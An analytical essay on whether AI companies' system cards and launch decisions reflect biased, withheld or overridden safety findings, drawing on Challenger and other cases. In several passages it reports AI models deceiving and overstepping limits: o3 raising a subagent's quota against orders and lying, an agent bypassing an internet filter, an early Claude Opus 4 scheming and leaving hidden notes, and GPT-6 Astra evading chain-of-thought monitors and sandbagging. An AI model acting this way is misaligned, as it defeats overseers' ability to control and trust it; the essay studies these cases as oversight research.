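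For an AI company, the system card takes the place of ExxonMobil's scientific papers, and the launch announcement that of its advertorials. Most of the internal memos are unavailable, and no equivalent of the temperature record exists to show later whether a safety forecast was right. Even so, an outsider can look for gaps between the test results and the conclusion in the system card, between the card and the announcement, and between what the company tested and what it published.

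In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results and declare their models safe enough, but usually don't explain how the results support that conclusion and often don't say what result would have changed their minds. He also argues that the companies test poorly, so the models are more capable than the scores suggest.

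One of his examples is OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for biological risk, which a model crosses if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The card lists four main tests:

| Test | o3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | None with people, but OpenAI wrote that the test was "reaching saturation" |
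| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Above 40% | 40% for the average person tested |
| 108 faulty laboratory protocols to fix | Below 54%, with one version above 42% | 54% for the experts' consensus, 42% for the median expert |
| Questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | From 63% to 80% | 80% for the experts' consensus, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile |

Stein-Perlman's claim that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the experts on the last three tests is too strong. No version of o3 beat the experts' consensus on the protocols or the know-how questions, and most versions did worse than the median expert on the protocols.

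His main criticism still holds, because the threshold concerns help for novices. A model slightly worse than a panel of PhD scientists could be very helpful to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. OpenAI also warned in the card that its tests give a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show that it is safe unless the company also estimates how much the tests missed.

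OpenAI did avoid the mistake in the hypothetical biology quiz, where refusals counted as wrong answers. It ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version of o3, which it had trained not to refuse. It also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. A company trying to hide the danger would probably not have volunteered that warning.

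A few months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, as Stein-Perlman recounts in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. So OpenAI's prediction in the o3 card was correct. This makes it more likely that its staff judged a close case sincerely, though it doesn't show that they classified o3 correctly.

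The gap in the o3 card resembles spin, since the results OpenAI printed leave more room for worry than its conclusion does. But the gap could also come from a biased finding or an override. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the results and made the decision. If the testers and the panel both believed that o3 fell short of the "High" threshold, any mistake was a biased finding or an honest error. If the testers recommended "High" and managers pressed the panel to decide otherwise, it was an override. The card would look the same in both cases, and only the panel's records or members could reveal which happened.

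### Weak tests

Stein-Perlman's complaint about poor testing concerns *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or clearer instructions. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model, while METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse.

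These errors all make models look safer, but that is weaker evidence of bias than usual. A bug in a scoring script can push a score up or down, but weak elicitation can only push it down, so even a careless team with no stake in the answer would produce errors in one direction. It would be more suspicious if a company used several attempts to measure abilities it wanted to sell and a single attempt to measure dangerous ones.

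Outside organizations can make the same mistakes as the companies. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that companies overstate the reliability of their tests for harmful goals and hidden abilities in models. A model may recognize that it is being tested, or deliberately do badly. Yet METR, an independent evaluator, broadly agreed with the companies that such tests were reliable, though with less certainty. If Redwood is right, commercial interest can't fully explain the companies' overconfidence, since METR reached a similar conclusion.

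Some outsiders think a company's conclusion did fit its evidence. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organization Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stronger ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It also found that automatically graded quizzes made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. New models quickly get near-perfect scores on such quizzes, and it's unclear what those scores imply about real weapons. Because this evidence is so weak, a precautionary conclusion is much easier to defend than a reassuring one.

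Better reporting would help outsiders judge safety findings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three companies' reports against STREAM, a list of the details that third parties need to review chemical and biological tests. A company could report every detail on the list and still draw the wrong conclusion, but readers could more easily see where its reasoning failed.

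### System cards and launch announcements

The o3 release also shows how an announcement can differ from a system card. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said outside experts had found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than the older o1 on difficult real-world tasks. The system card reported that o3 hallucinated, or made up false information, 33% of the time on PersonQA, a test that asks a model for facts about people, compared with 16% for o1. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted within days that this section of the card was attracting a lot of attention. Zvi, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, also concluded that o3 hallucinated "remarkably often by today's standards".

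Both numbers can be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes in programming and consulting while inventing more facts about people. OpenAI's explanation in the card was that o3 made more claims overall, so it gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. But someone who read only the announcement would have learned that errors had fallen without learning that hallucinations had doubled on one test.

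As in ExxonMobil's case, this is evidence against a biased finding, because OpenAI's researchers measured the problem and published it. The finding wasn't withheld either, since anyone could read the card. The gap between the finding and the public claim is also much smaller than in ExxonMobil's case, because ExxonMobil's advertorials contradicted its own science, while OpenAI chose a favorable result for its announcement, as most advertisers do.

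A more recent example concerns ability rather than safety. In its September 2026 post *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that connects a model to the test) that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies.

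OpenAI's claim is accurate for the first harness but misleading as a comparison with other models. Readers could find this out because an outside organization ran the test and published both scores, which rarely happens with a company's internal safety tests.

The 99.9% score suggests a useful check, though it isn't evidence about whether Astra is safe. A company that can raise a score from 62.7% to 99.9% with better software knows how much elicitation matters. An outsider could ask whether the company used equally good software in its tests for dangerous abilities. If it used the best harness for the advertisement and a basic one for the biology test, that would be decent evidence of bias in its choice of methods.

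### Missing and late reports

Companies sometimes release models without a system card to compare with their public claims. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. Stein-Perlman adds that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but didn't share the results, and that Amazon also reported a small amount of testing on its Nova models without sharing the results.

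Meta and Amazon had results, so their silence is a reason to suspect unfavorable ones, though the results may just have been dull or weak. When a card is late, the company may have had its results on launch day and taken weeks to write them up, in which case it briefly withheld a finding. Or it may have launched before finishing the tests, in which case managers had no complete finding to override and chose not to wait for one. The test dates would usually show which happened, so companies should publish them.

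Companies can also add to a card long after the launch. OpenAI added a section to the o3 card on April 24, 2026, a year after releasing the model. The new section covers whether people can detect bad behavior by reading the model's written reasoning. Anyone who uses the card to judge the launch therefore needs the original version.

A published card can also omit how a model performs without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies need to test models both before and after adding safeguards and report both results. Suppose a model answers 90% of dangerous questions without its safeguards and 2% with them. If the company publishes only the 2%, readers learn how the product normally behaves but not what somebody could do after stealing the model or getting around the safeguards.

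### Unpublished safety research

AI companies do safety research beyond testing particular models. The 2025 post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects evidence that leading companies keep some of it private. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. According to the *Financial Times*, Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former researchers said it had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. An Anthropic researcher described colleagues as "generally very free to publish", but said they weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

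Accounts from the same company also conflict. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it publishes most of its research relevant to extinction risk, though he warned that his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, who used to work there, said he had met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher at the company said that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. (Staff later made similar complaints about OpenAI's economic research.)

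The post lists several reasons why a company might hoard safety research, such as wanting a reputation as the only safe lab or an advantage when regulation tightens. Another is wanting to conceal that managers overrode a finding. If researchers discover a way to make a model safer and managers decide that it costs too much, publishing the method would invite people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

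There are many innocent explanations, and even according to the post, they may be enough. Writing a good paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next model. Some safety work is small engineering improvements that no journal would want. Publishing ways around a model's safeguards could help criminals, and some safety techniques would also help competitors build more powerful models. Publishing early results might cause a false alarm.

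Most of these explanations predict a different pattern from hoarding. If researchers are just busy, they should leave good and bad news unpublished about equally often. If the company is protecting its image, flattering results should get through review faster than embarrassing ones. The former researcher's remark about problems without solutions fits the second pattern, but a reviewer worried about helping criminals might also hold back papers on such problems. A list of submitted papers, with the reviewers' decisions and reasons, would help distinguish the two motives.

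Both patterns are more relevant to withholding than to bias. An unpublished study may have been excellent, and the managers may have read it and acted on it, but the public can't tell.

### When a company publishes bad news

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. The o3 card includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which o3 was told not to change the computing quota of a subagent (an AI agent it was delegating work to). o3 raised the quota from 100 to 500 credits anyway, then lied about it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

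A disclosure like this shows that staff found a problem and the company let it be published. That is good evidence against bias and withholding for that result, but weak evidence about the company's other results. Suppose an open company has an 80% chance of publishing each bad result and a secretive one has a 30% chance. If each has ten bad results, the secretive company will still publish at least one about 97% of the time. One embarrassing disclosure therefore barely helps an outsider distinguish the two companies. The outsider would need to know how many bad results each company had.

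A company that is candid in its technical reports may not be candid elsewhere. ExxonMobil's scientists acknowledged human-caused warming in journals for years while the company's advertorials cast doubt on it. A company can also disclose a risk and still take it, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra despite weaker monitoring.

Skeptics object that alarming results can work as advertising. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, it was also telling customers that the model could find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems, a capability a security company might well want to buy. The announcement could be true and still be good publicity, so on its own it is weak evidence that OpenAI is willing to publish news that hurts it.

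The objection works less well for results that reveal a defect without revealing an impressive ability. o3 made up facts about people twice as often as o1 did, a result that would attract few customers. The internet filter case falls in between, because an agent that gets around a restriction may seem clever, but the company that set the restriction seems careless.

The cost of a company's response is another useful clue. After the filter incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A long pause would be an expensive way to get publicity, so it makes the alarm more credible. But OpenAI decides how long the pause lasts and which models count as its most capable, and outsiders would need its computing records to know how much work stopped.

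## Launch decisions set beside the warnings that preceded them

When a warning that preceded a launch becomes public, an outsider can check the warning and the launch decision against the four conditions for an override: the finding was specific, it reached the decider intact, rules or advisers supported it, and nobody had answered it on the record. The best-documented case is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and people still disagree about whether the safety finding was biased or overridden.

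### The night before *Challenger*

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the company.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the evening before the launch from testimony, the engineers' charts and a fax:

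1. Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. In a conference call, the company advised NASA not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or above, the coldest on any earlier flight. Cold rubber is stiffer, so the rings might seal too late.
2. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the advice, but added that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the engineers' reading of the data.
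3. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation.
4. Thiokol faxed NASA its new recommendation to launch, with reasons.
5. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, at about 11:30 p.m. They discussed rough seas where ships would recover the boosters. Mulloy didn't mention the engineers' objections.

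The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had gone against their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". That sounds like a textbook override. There was a specific finding, and the company's own experts opposed the launch. But the other two conditions cause trouble:

| Decision-makers | Did the warning reach them intact? | Was there a recorded reason to reject it? |
|---|---|---|
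| Thiokol's four managers | Yes | Yes, in the fax |
| Marshall's managers on the call | Yes | Yes, in the fax |
| Senior officials responsible for the launch | No | They had no warning to reject |

Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said they wouldn't have launched below 53°F if they had known. For these officials, the failure was bias at the internal report stage, because Thiokol's conclusion had changed before it reached them.

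For the managers who did hear the warning, the answer depends on how good the reasons in the fax were. They had agreed that the temperature data were inconclusive, that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that a second ring would hold if the first one failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked the argument about a margin of three. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three. The same reasoning applies to the O-rings, which weren't supposed to erode at all.

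The margin also concerned how much of a ring could burn away, while the engineers were worried that a cold ring would seal too slowly. The reply therefore largely failed to address the finding, and someone could reasonably say that it doesn't count as a counter-analysis, especially since the managers produced it in half an hour, after their customer had rejected the first answer. Still, they may have believed it. If so, Thiokol's interests had turned a sound finding into a biased one in a single evening.

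The engineers had also presented weak evidence for a correct conclusion. When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. A better analysis would have compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage, as the Rogers Commission's history of the joint does. The rings had suffered damage on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would be about 0.3%.

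### Years of accepted damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. Her account relies less on what managers said the night before the launch than on the long series of engineering decisions that preceded it. Engineers found damage, analyzed it and tried to fix it, for example with heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*.

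In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings didn't look like warnings at the time. A damaged flight was often followed by one with less damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually damage became so common that it looked like normal operation. Senior officials depended on the project's own analysis, so mistakes in that analysis passed up through the review process without anyone needing to hide them.

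If Vaughan is right, most of the failure was in the findings. Schedule pressure would make them biased, although some of the errors may have been honest ones about a machine nobody fully understood.

The Commission's transcripts partly support her. Boisjoly's main chart came from an earlier presentation and included the rationale for continuing to fly. He testified that he had been comfortable with flights within the range of past experience. NASA had placed a formal launch constraint on the joint in July 1985, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project hadn't classified the erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never appeared in the reports that would have alerted Aldrich.

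Other evidence fits her account less well. According to the Commission's history, NASA didn't accept its own engineers' judgment that the joint's design was unacceptable, and minimized the problem in management briefings as the damage got worse. So some people had never accepted the damage as normal.

The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is a rough test of the two accounts. Foam had struck the shuttle, and NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. By then, the managers responsible for the *Challenger* decision had moved to other jobs or retired, and NASA had rewritten its procedures. If the problem had been a few managers who ignored engineers, replacing them should have helped more. But NASA never gave its central safety office the authority that the Commission had recommended, so *Columbia* doesn't refute the Commission.

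The two accounts are compatible because Vaughan explains why NASA kept flying with damaged joints for years, while the Commission explains why NASA launched on an unusually cold morning. The earlier decisions to fly also made the last one easier, because the managers based their margin of three on the damage that NASA had learned to accept. A biased finding can thus become the recorded reason for dismissing a sound one. An outsider who finds a written counter-analysis should check where its assumptions came from.

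### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the lower figure, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also collected separate estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
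|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

In Feynman's report, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, gave a risk estimate closer to management's than to that of NASA's engineers at Marshall. The report is therefore not the simple contrast between engineers and managers that people often cite it as. The independent consultant was the most worried, and Rocketdyne's engineers were less worried than NASA's. This pattern is consistent with a funding effect, but four estimates are far too few to establish one.

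The gap between the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and management's 1 in 100,000 doesn't show that management overrode the engineers, because managers may have sincerely believed their own figure. In that case their finding was badly biased, and it gave them every reason to launch. If they instead believed 1 in 100 but told Congress 1 in 100,000, they were withholding a sound finding. Feynman left both possibilities open when he wrote that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for internal or external consumption". Records of which figure managers used in their own planning would help to decide between them.

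The shuttle's flight record couldn't show who was right about the risk. Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The chance of that was about 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and nearly 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. Those probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.27, so the safe flights should have given NASA very little added confidence in the lower estimate.

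### GPT-4o and the flattering update

The first dispute over GPT-4o concerned its original release in May 2024. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week and had sent staff invitations to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. The report, like the similar allegation in the Raine lawsuit, points to a biased finding rather than an override, because it didn't identify a specific danger that the testers had found. OpenAI has since changed its models and its testing, so this launch reveals little about its current practice.

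The records are better for an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. However, some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of users' positive response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

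Both failures seem to have occurred in this launch. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time without adding it to the tests required before release, so its findings were more reassuring than they should have been. Managers then received a warning from people employed to notice such problems, but decided the test results mattered more. Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake, writing that OpenAI had trusted its automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

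The A/B test was especially misleading because people often enjoy flattery, so a more flattering model could score better. Running the test on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result. Judging a heart drug by its effect on irregular heartbeats instead of deaths has the same problem. OpenAI had also used a version of this measure in training, by rewarding the model for responses that users rated with a thumbs-up.

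Accounts differ on whether the testers' warning was specific enough to count as a finding. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. That description is specific enough to be a finding, whereas "slightly off" expresses only general unease. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The dated Slack messages could show which description is closer to what managers heard.

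The third condition is also only half met. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, but the company didn't treat a violation as a reason to stop a launch. It has since promised to block launches over problems of this kind, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' opinions. If OpenAI ignored a similar warning now, that would be much easier to call an override.

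The decision to withdraw the update may be more revealing than the decision to release it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman acknowledged this in a post about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI didn't go back further because the March version was better than earlier ones at math, science and coding. By then nobody could dismiss the problem as only a feeling. OpenAI had a reason for accepting the risk, but the article doesn't establish whether anyone weighed that reason against the danger to vulnerable users, or wrote it down.

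### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card reporting that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model, even internally. Apollo gave this advice because the early version schemed and deceived people at such high rates when deception was useful. In Apollo's tests, it tried to write self-spreading computer programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

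Anthropic didn't release the early version that Apollo tested, so a headline like "Anthropic released a model against its evaluator's advice" would be misleading. Anthropic wrote that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions, that it had largely fixed this, and that in its own tests the final model behaved roughly like other released models.

That answer addresses the warning, so on this evidence the public launch wasn't an override. But it makes the decision depend on a new finding that the fix had worked, which Anthropic produced itself while preparing to launch. The published advice covered only the early version. A second assessment by Apollo would have been better evidence.

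Apollo's advice also covered use of the early version inside Anthropic, which outsiders can't observe. If staff kept using it for ordinary work after Apollo reported, managers may have overridden the advice internally while following it in public. Dated access logs would show whether this use continued.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had two unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra before it released the model on September 3, 2026. One was about hacking. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its safety framework required. Eleven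 days later, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused.

In response to this finding, OpenAI delayed parts of the work, strengthened its security, and at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company concluded that these safeguards were sufficient under its framework. An outsider may doubt that judgment, but launching after doing what the framework requires doesn't override the finding.

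The other finding is harder to classify. Models like Astra write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer. Monitoring systems read it for signs of bad behavior, and *monitorability* is how well that works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

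Gizmodo quotes the system card's description of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. It also notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had coauthored a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". The paper was a general warning, but the tests of Astra produced a specific finding. OpenAI listed that finding in its launch summary, so the people who approved the release presumably knew about it.

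OpenAI gave reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The evasion had mostly appeared when testers told the model to evade, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. For example, OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added automatic monitoring wherever outside users let Astra operate tools.

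These reasons address the finding but have weaknesses. The new monitors check the model's reasoning as well as its actions, so they partly depend on the thing that got worse. And if a model can hide deliberate failure on a test, good behavior on other tests is less reassuring. OpenAI seems to have recognized part of the problem. On September 9, six days after the launch, it clarified how the trap test related to Astra's training and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Someone judging the launch decision needs to know how much of this the managers had heard by September 3.

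The public record also doesn't satisfy the third condition. OpenAI describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research program, but its overview doesn't mention a rule that a decline in monitorability should stop a release. The case that an override occurred would be much stronger if a record showed that the company's safety advisers had asked for a delay because of such a decline.

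The most important decision may also have come long before the launch. Fortune (2026) reports that experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same part of a model repeatedly so that the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, since it hadn't necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. If it did make Astra harder to monitor, managers accepted much of the risk when they approved the design. An investigator who examined only the launch week would miss any warnings from when the design was approved.

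### Publishing a warning and launching anyway

Most launches of powerful models involve some bad results, and managers are supposed to weigh them. OpenAI therefore wasn't admitting wrongdoing simply by describing a danger in Astra's system card and releasing the model on the same day. Even Boisjoly, who had argued unsuccessfully against launching *Challenger*, told the Rogers Commission that managers have the right to hear an engineer's input and then make their own decision.

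Publishing a warning may even be evidence against an override, because a manager who has no good answer to a warning has a motive to leave it out of the system card. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies publish the relevant warning before 80% of defensible launches but before only 40% of overrides. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so an outsider who began with even odds should lower the probability of an override to about 33% on seeing the warning published.

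The inference changes if the company's own rules forbade a launch after such a result, because launching anyway would be an open override. An outsider should therefore read the company's framework alongside the warning to see whether the rules required a halt, more safeguards or nothing.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. If the report is correct, the people in charge received a sound but unwelcome finding and acted on it.

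This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can find problems and that its managers sometimes act on them. It's weaker evidence about the September release, because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved in tests, while GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. A company could stop models that misbehave and release models that are only less transparent without contradicting itself. Critics of that policy would be disagreeing with OpenAI about risk, not accusing it of ignoring its researchers.

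The circumstances had changed too. Days before the report, OpenAI had disclosed the internet filter incident and announced its pause. Another incident would have been very damaging to the company. The same test result might not have stopped a launch in a calmer month. Outsiders can't check, because they can't tell from one cancelled release how many similar results OpenAI had accepted before.

### Changing the rule first

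A company can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. Feynman describes this happening with the shuttle's engines. The original idea was to certify an engine for a certain running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the margin. Then people argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed.

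Each change had an argument behind it, and the last one may have been correct, since cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But anyone who checked only whether the engines met the current rule would have found nothing wrong.

AI companies have also changed their rules close to a launch. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The timing makes it look as if Anthropic dropped a requirement it couldn't meet, though a company may also discover that a rule is unrealistic only when it first has to follow it.

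Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

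The argument about competitors is serious, and Anthropic made it openly. But because it concerns what other companies are doing, it would apply equally to a mildly worrying result and a terrifying one. If Anthropic used it to justify a particular launch, it would be a recorded reason for accepting the risk, but not a reason to doubt the finding. An outsider should expect Anthropic to explain why the argument outweighs that specific danger.

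The second argument is that if the tests are unclear, a strict rule could force a company to stop over a false alarm. But unclear tests could also miss a real danger, so the uncertainty is at least as good a reason for better tests as for a looser rule.

An outsider would need to know which test results the company had when it changed the rules to judge whether the change concealed an override. If a model had already failed under the old rule, the change was effectively the launch decision, and the four conditions should apply to the day it was made. If there was no such result, there was no finding to override, even if the new rule is worse. Dated policy drafts and test reports would show the order of events.

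Loosening a rule can also change whether findings are more likely to be biased or overridden. A strict rule gives managers who want to launch a reason to avoid or influence the test. If they are allowed to launch despite a bad score, they can accept the risk without interfering with the testers. So after a company drops a binding commitment, the findings it publishes may be less biased, but it may act on fewer of them.

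## Resignations, dismissals and open letters

Policy drafts and test reports usually stay inside a company, so outsiders often have to rely on people who saw them. AI researchers have quit in newspaper essays, signed open letters and talked anonymously to reporters. News coverage tends to treat all of them as safety whistleblowers, but their complaints suggest different failures:

| Complaint | Failure it suggests | What would strengthen it |
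|---|---|---|
| "I could not publish this" | Biased or withheld findings | The draft, the reviewers' comments and the published version |
| "They did not act on this" | Override | A dated result and the name of the person who received it |
| "We are moving too fast" | Neither in particular | A test that somebody cut short, or a result that somebody ignored |

The complaint about speed is ambiguous because haste can weaken the tests or lead managers to give the results too little attention. The complaint can also express a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, even if the research is sound and managers have responded to it.

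### Research that staff could not publish

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020, she and several coauthors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the energy needed to train them and the prejudices they absorb from text on the web. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if they were not met. Google said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

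Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had submitted the paper only a day before its deadline. He also said it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. That criticism may be fair, but Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. If Google applied the stricter check only to critical papers, it would have biased its published research even if every reviewer comment was correct.

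The paper mostly reviewed other people's work, so Google wasn't hiding a test result, and the paper was published in 2021 anyway. Reuters reported better evidence later that December, about Google's review of "sensitive topics". Researchers working on subjects such as face analysis, race or political affiliation had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff first. The instruction to "strike a positive tone" concerned a paper on content recommendation systems. According to Reuters, a draft raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

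An outsider can judge those two versions without deciding whether Gebru resigned. They suggest that readers got a biased conclusion while a more worrying one stayed in the company's files, much as happened with gabapentin.

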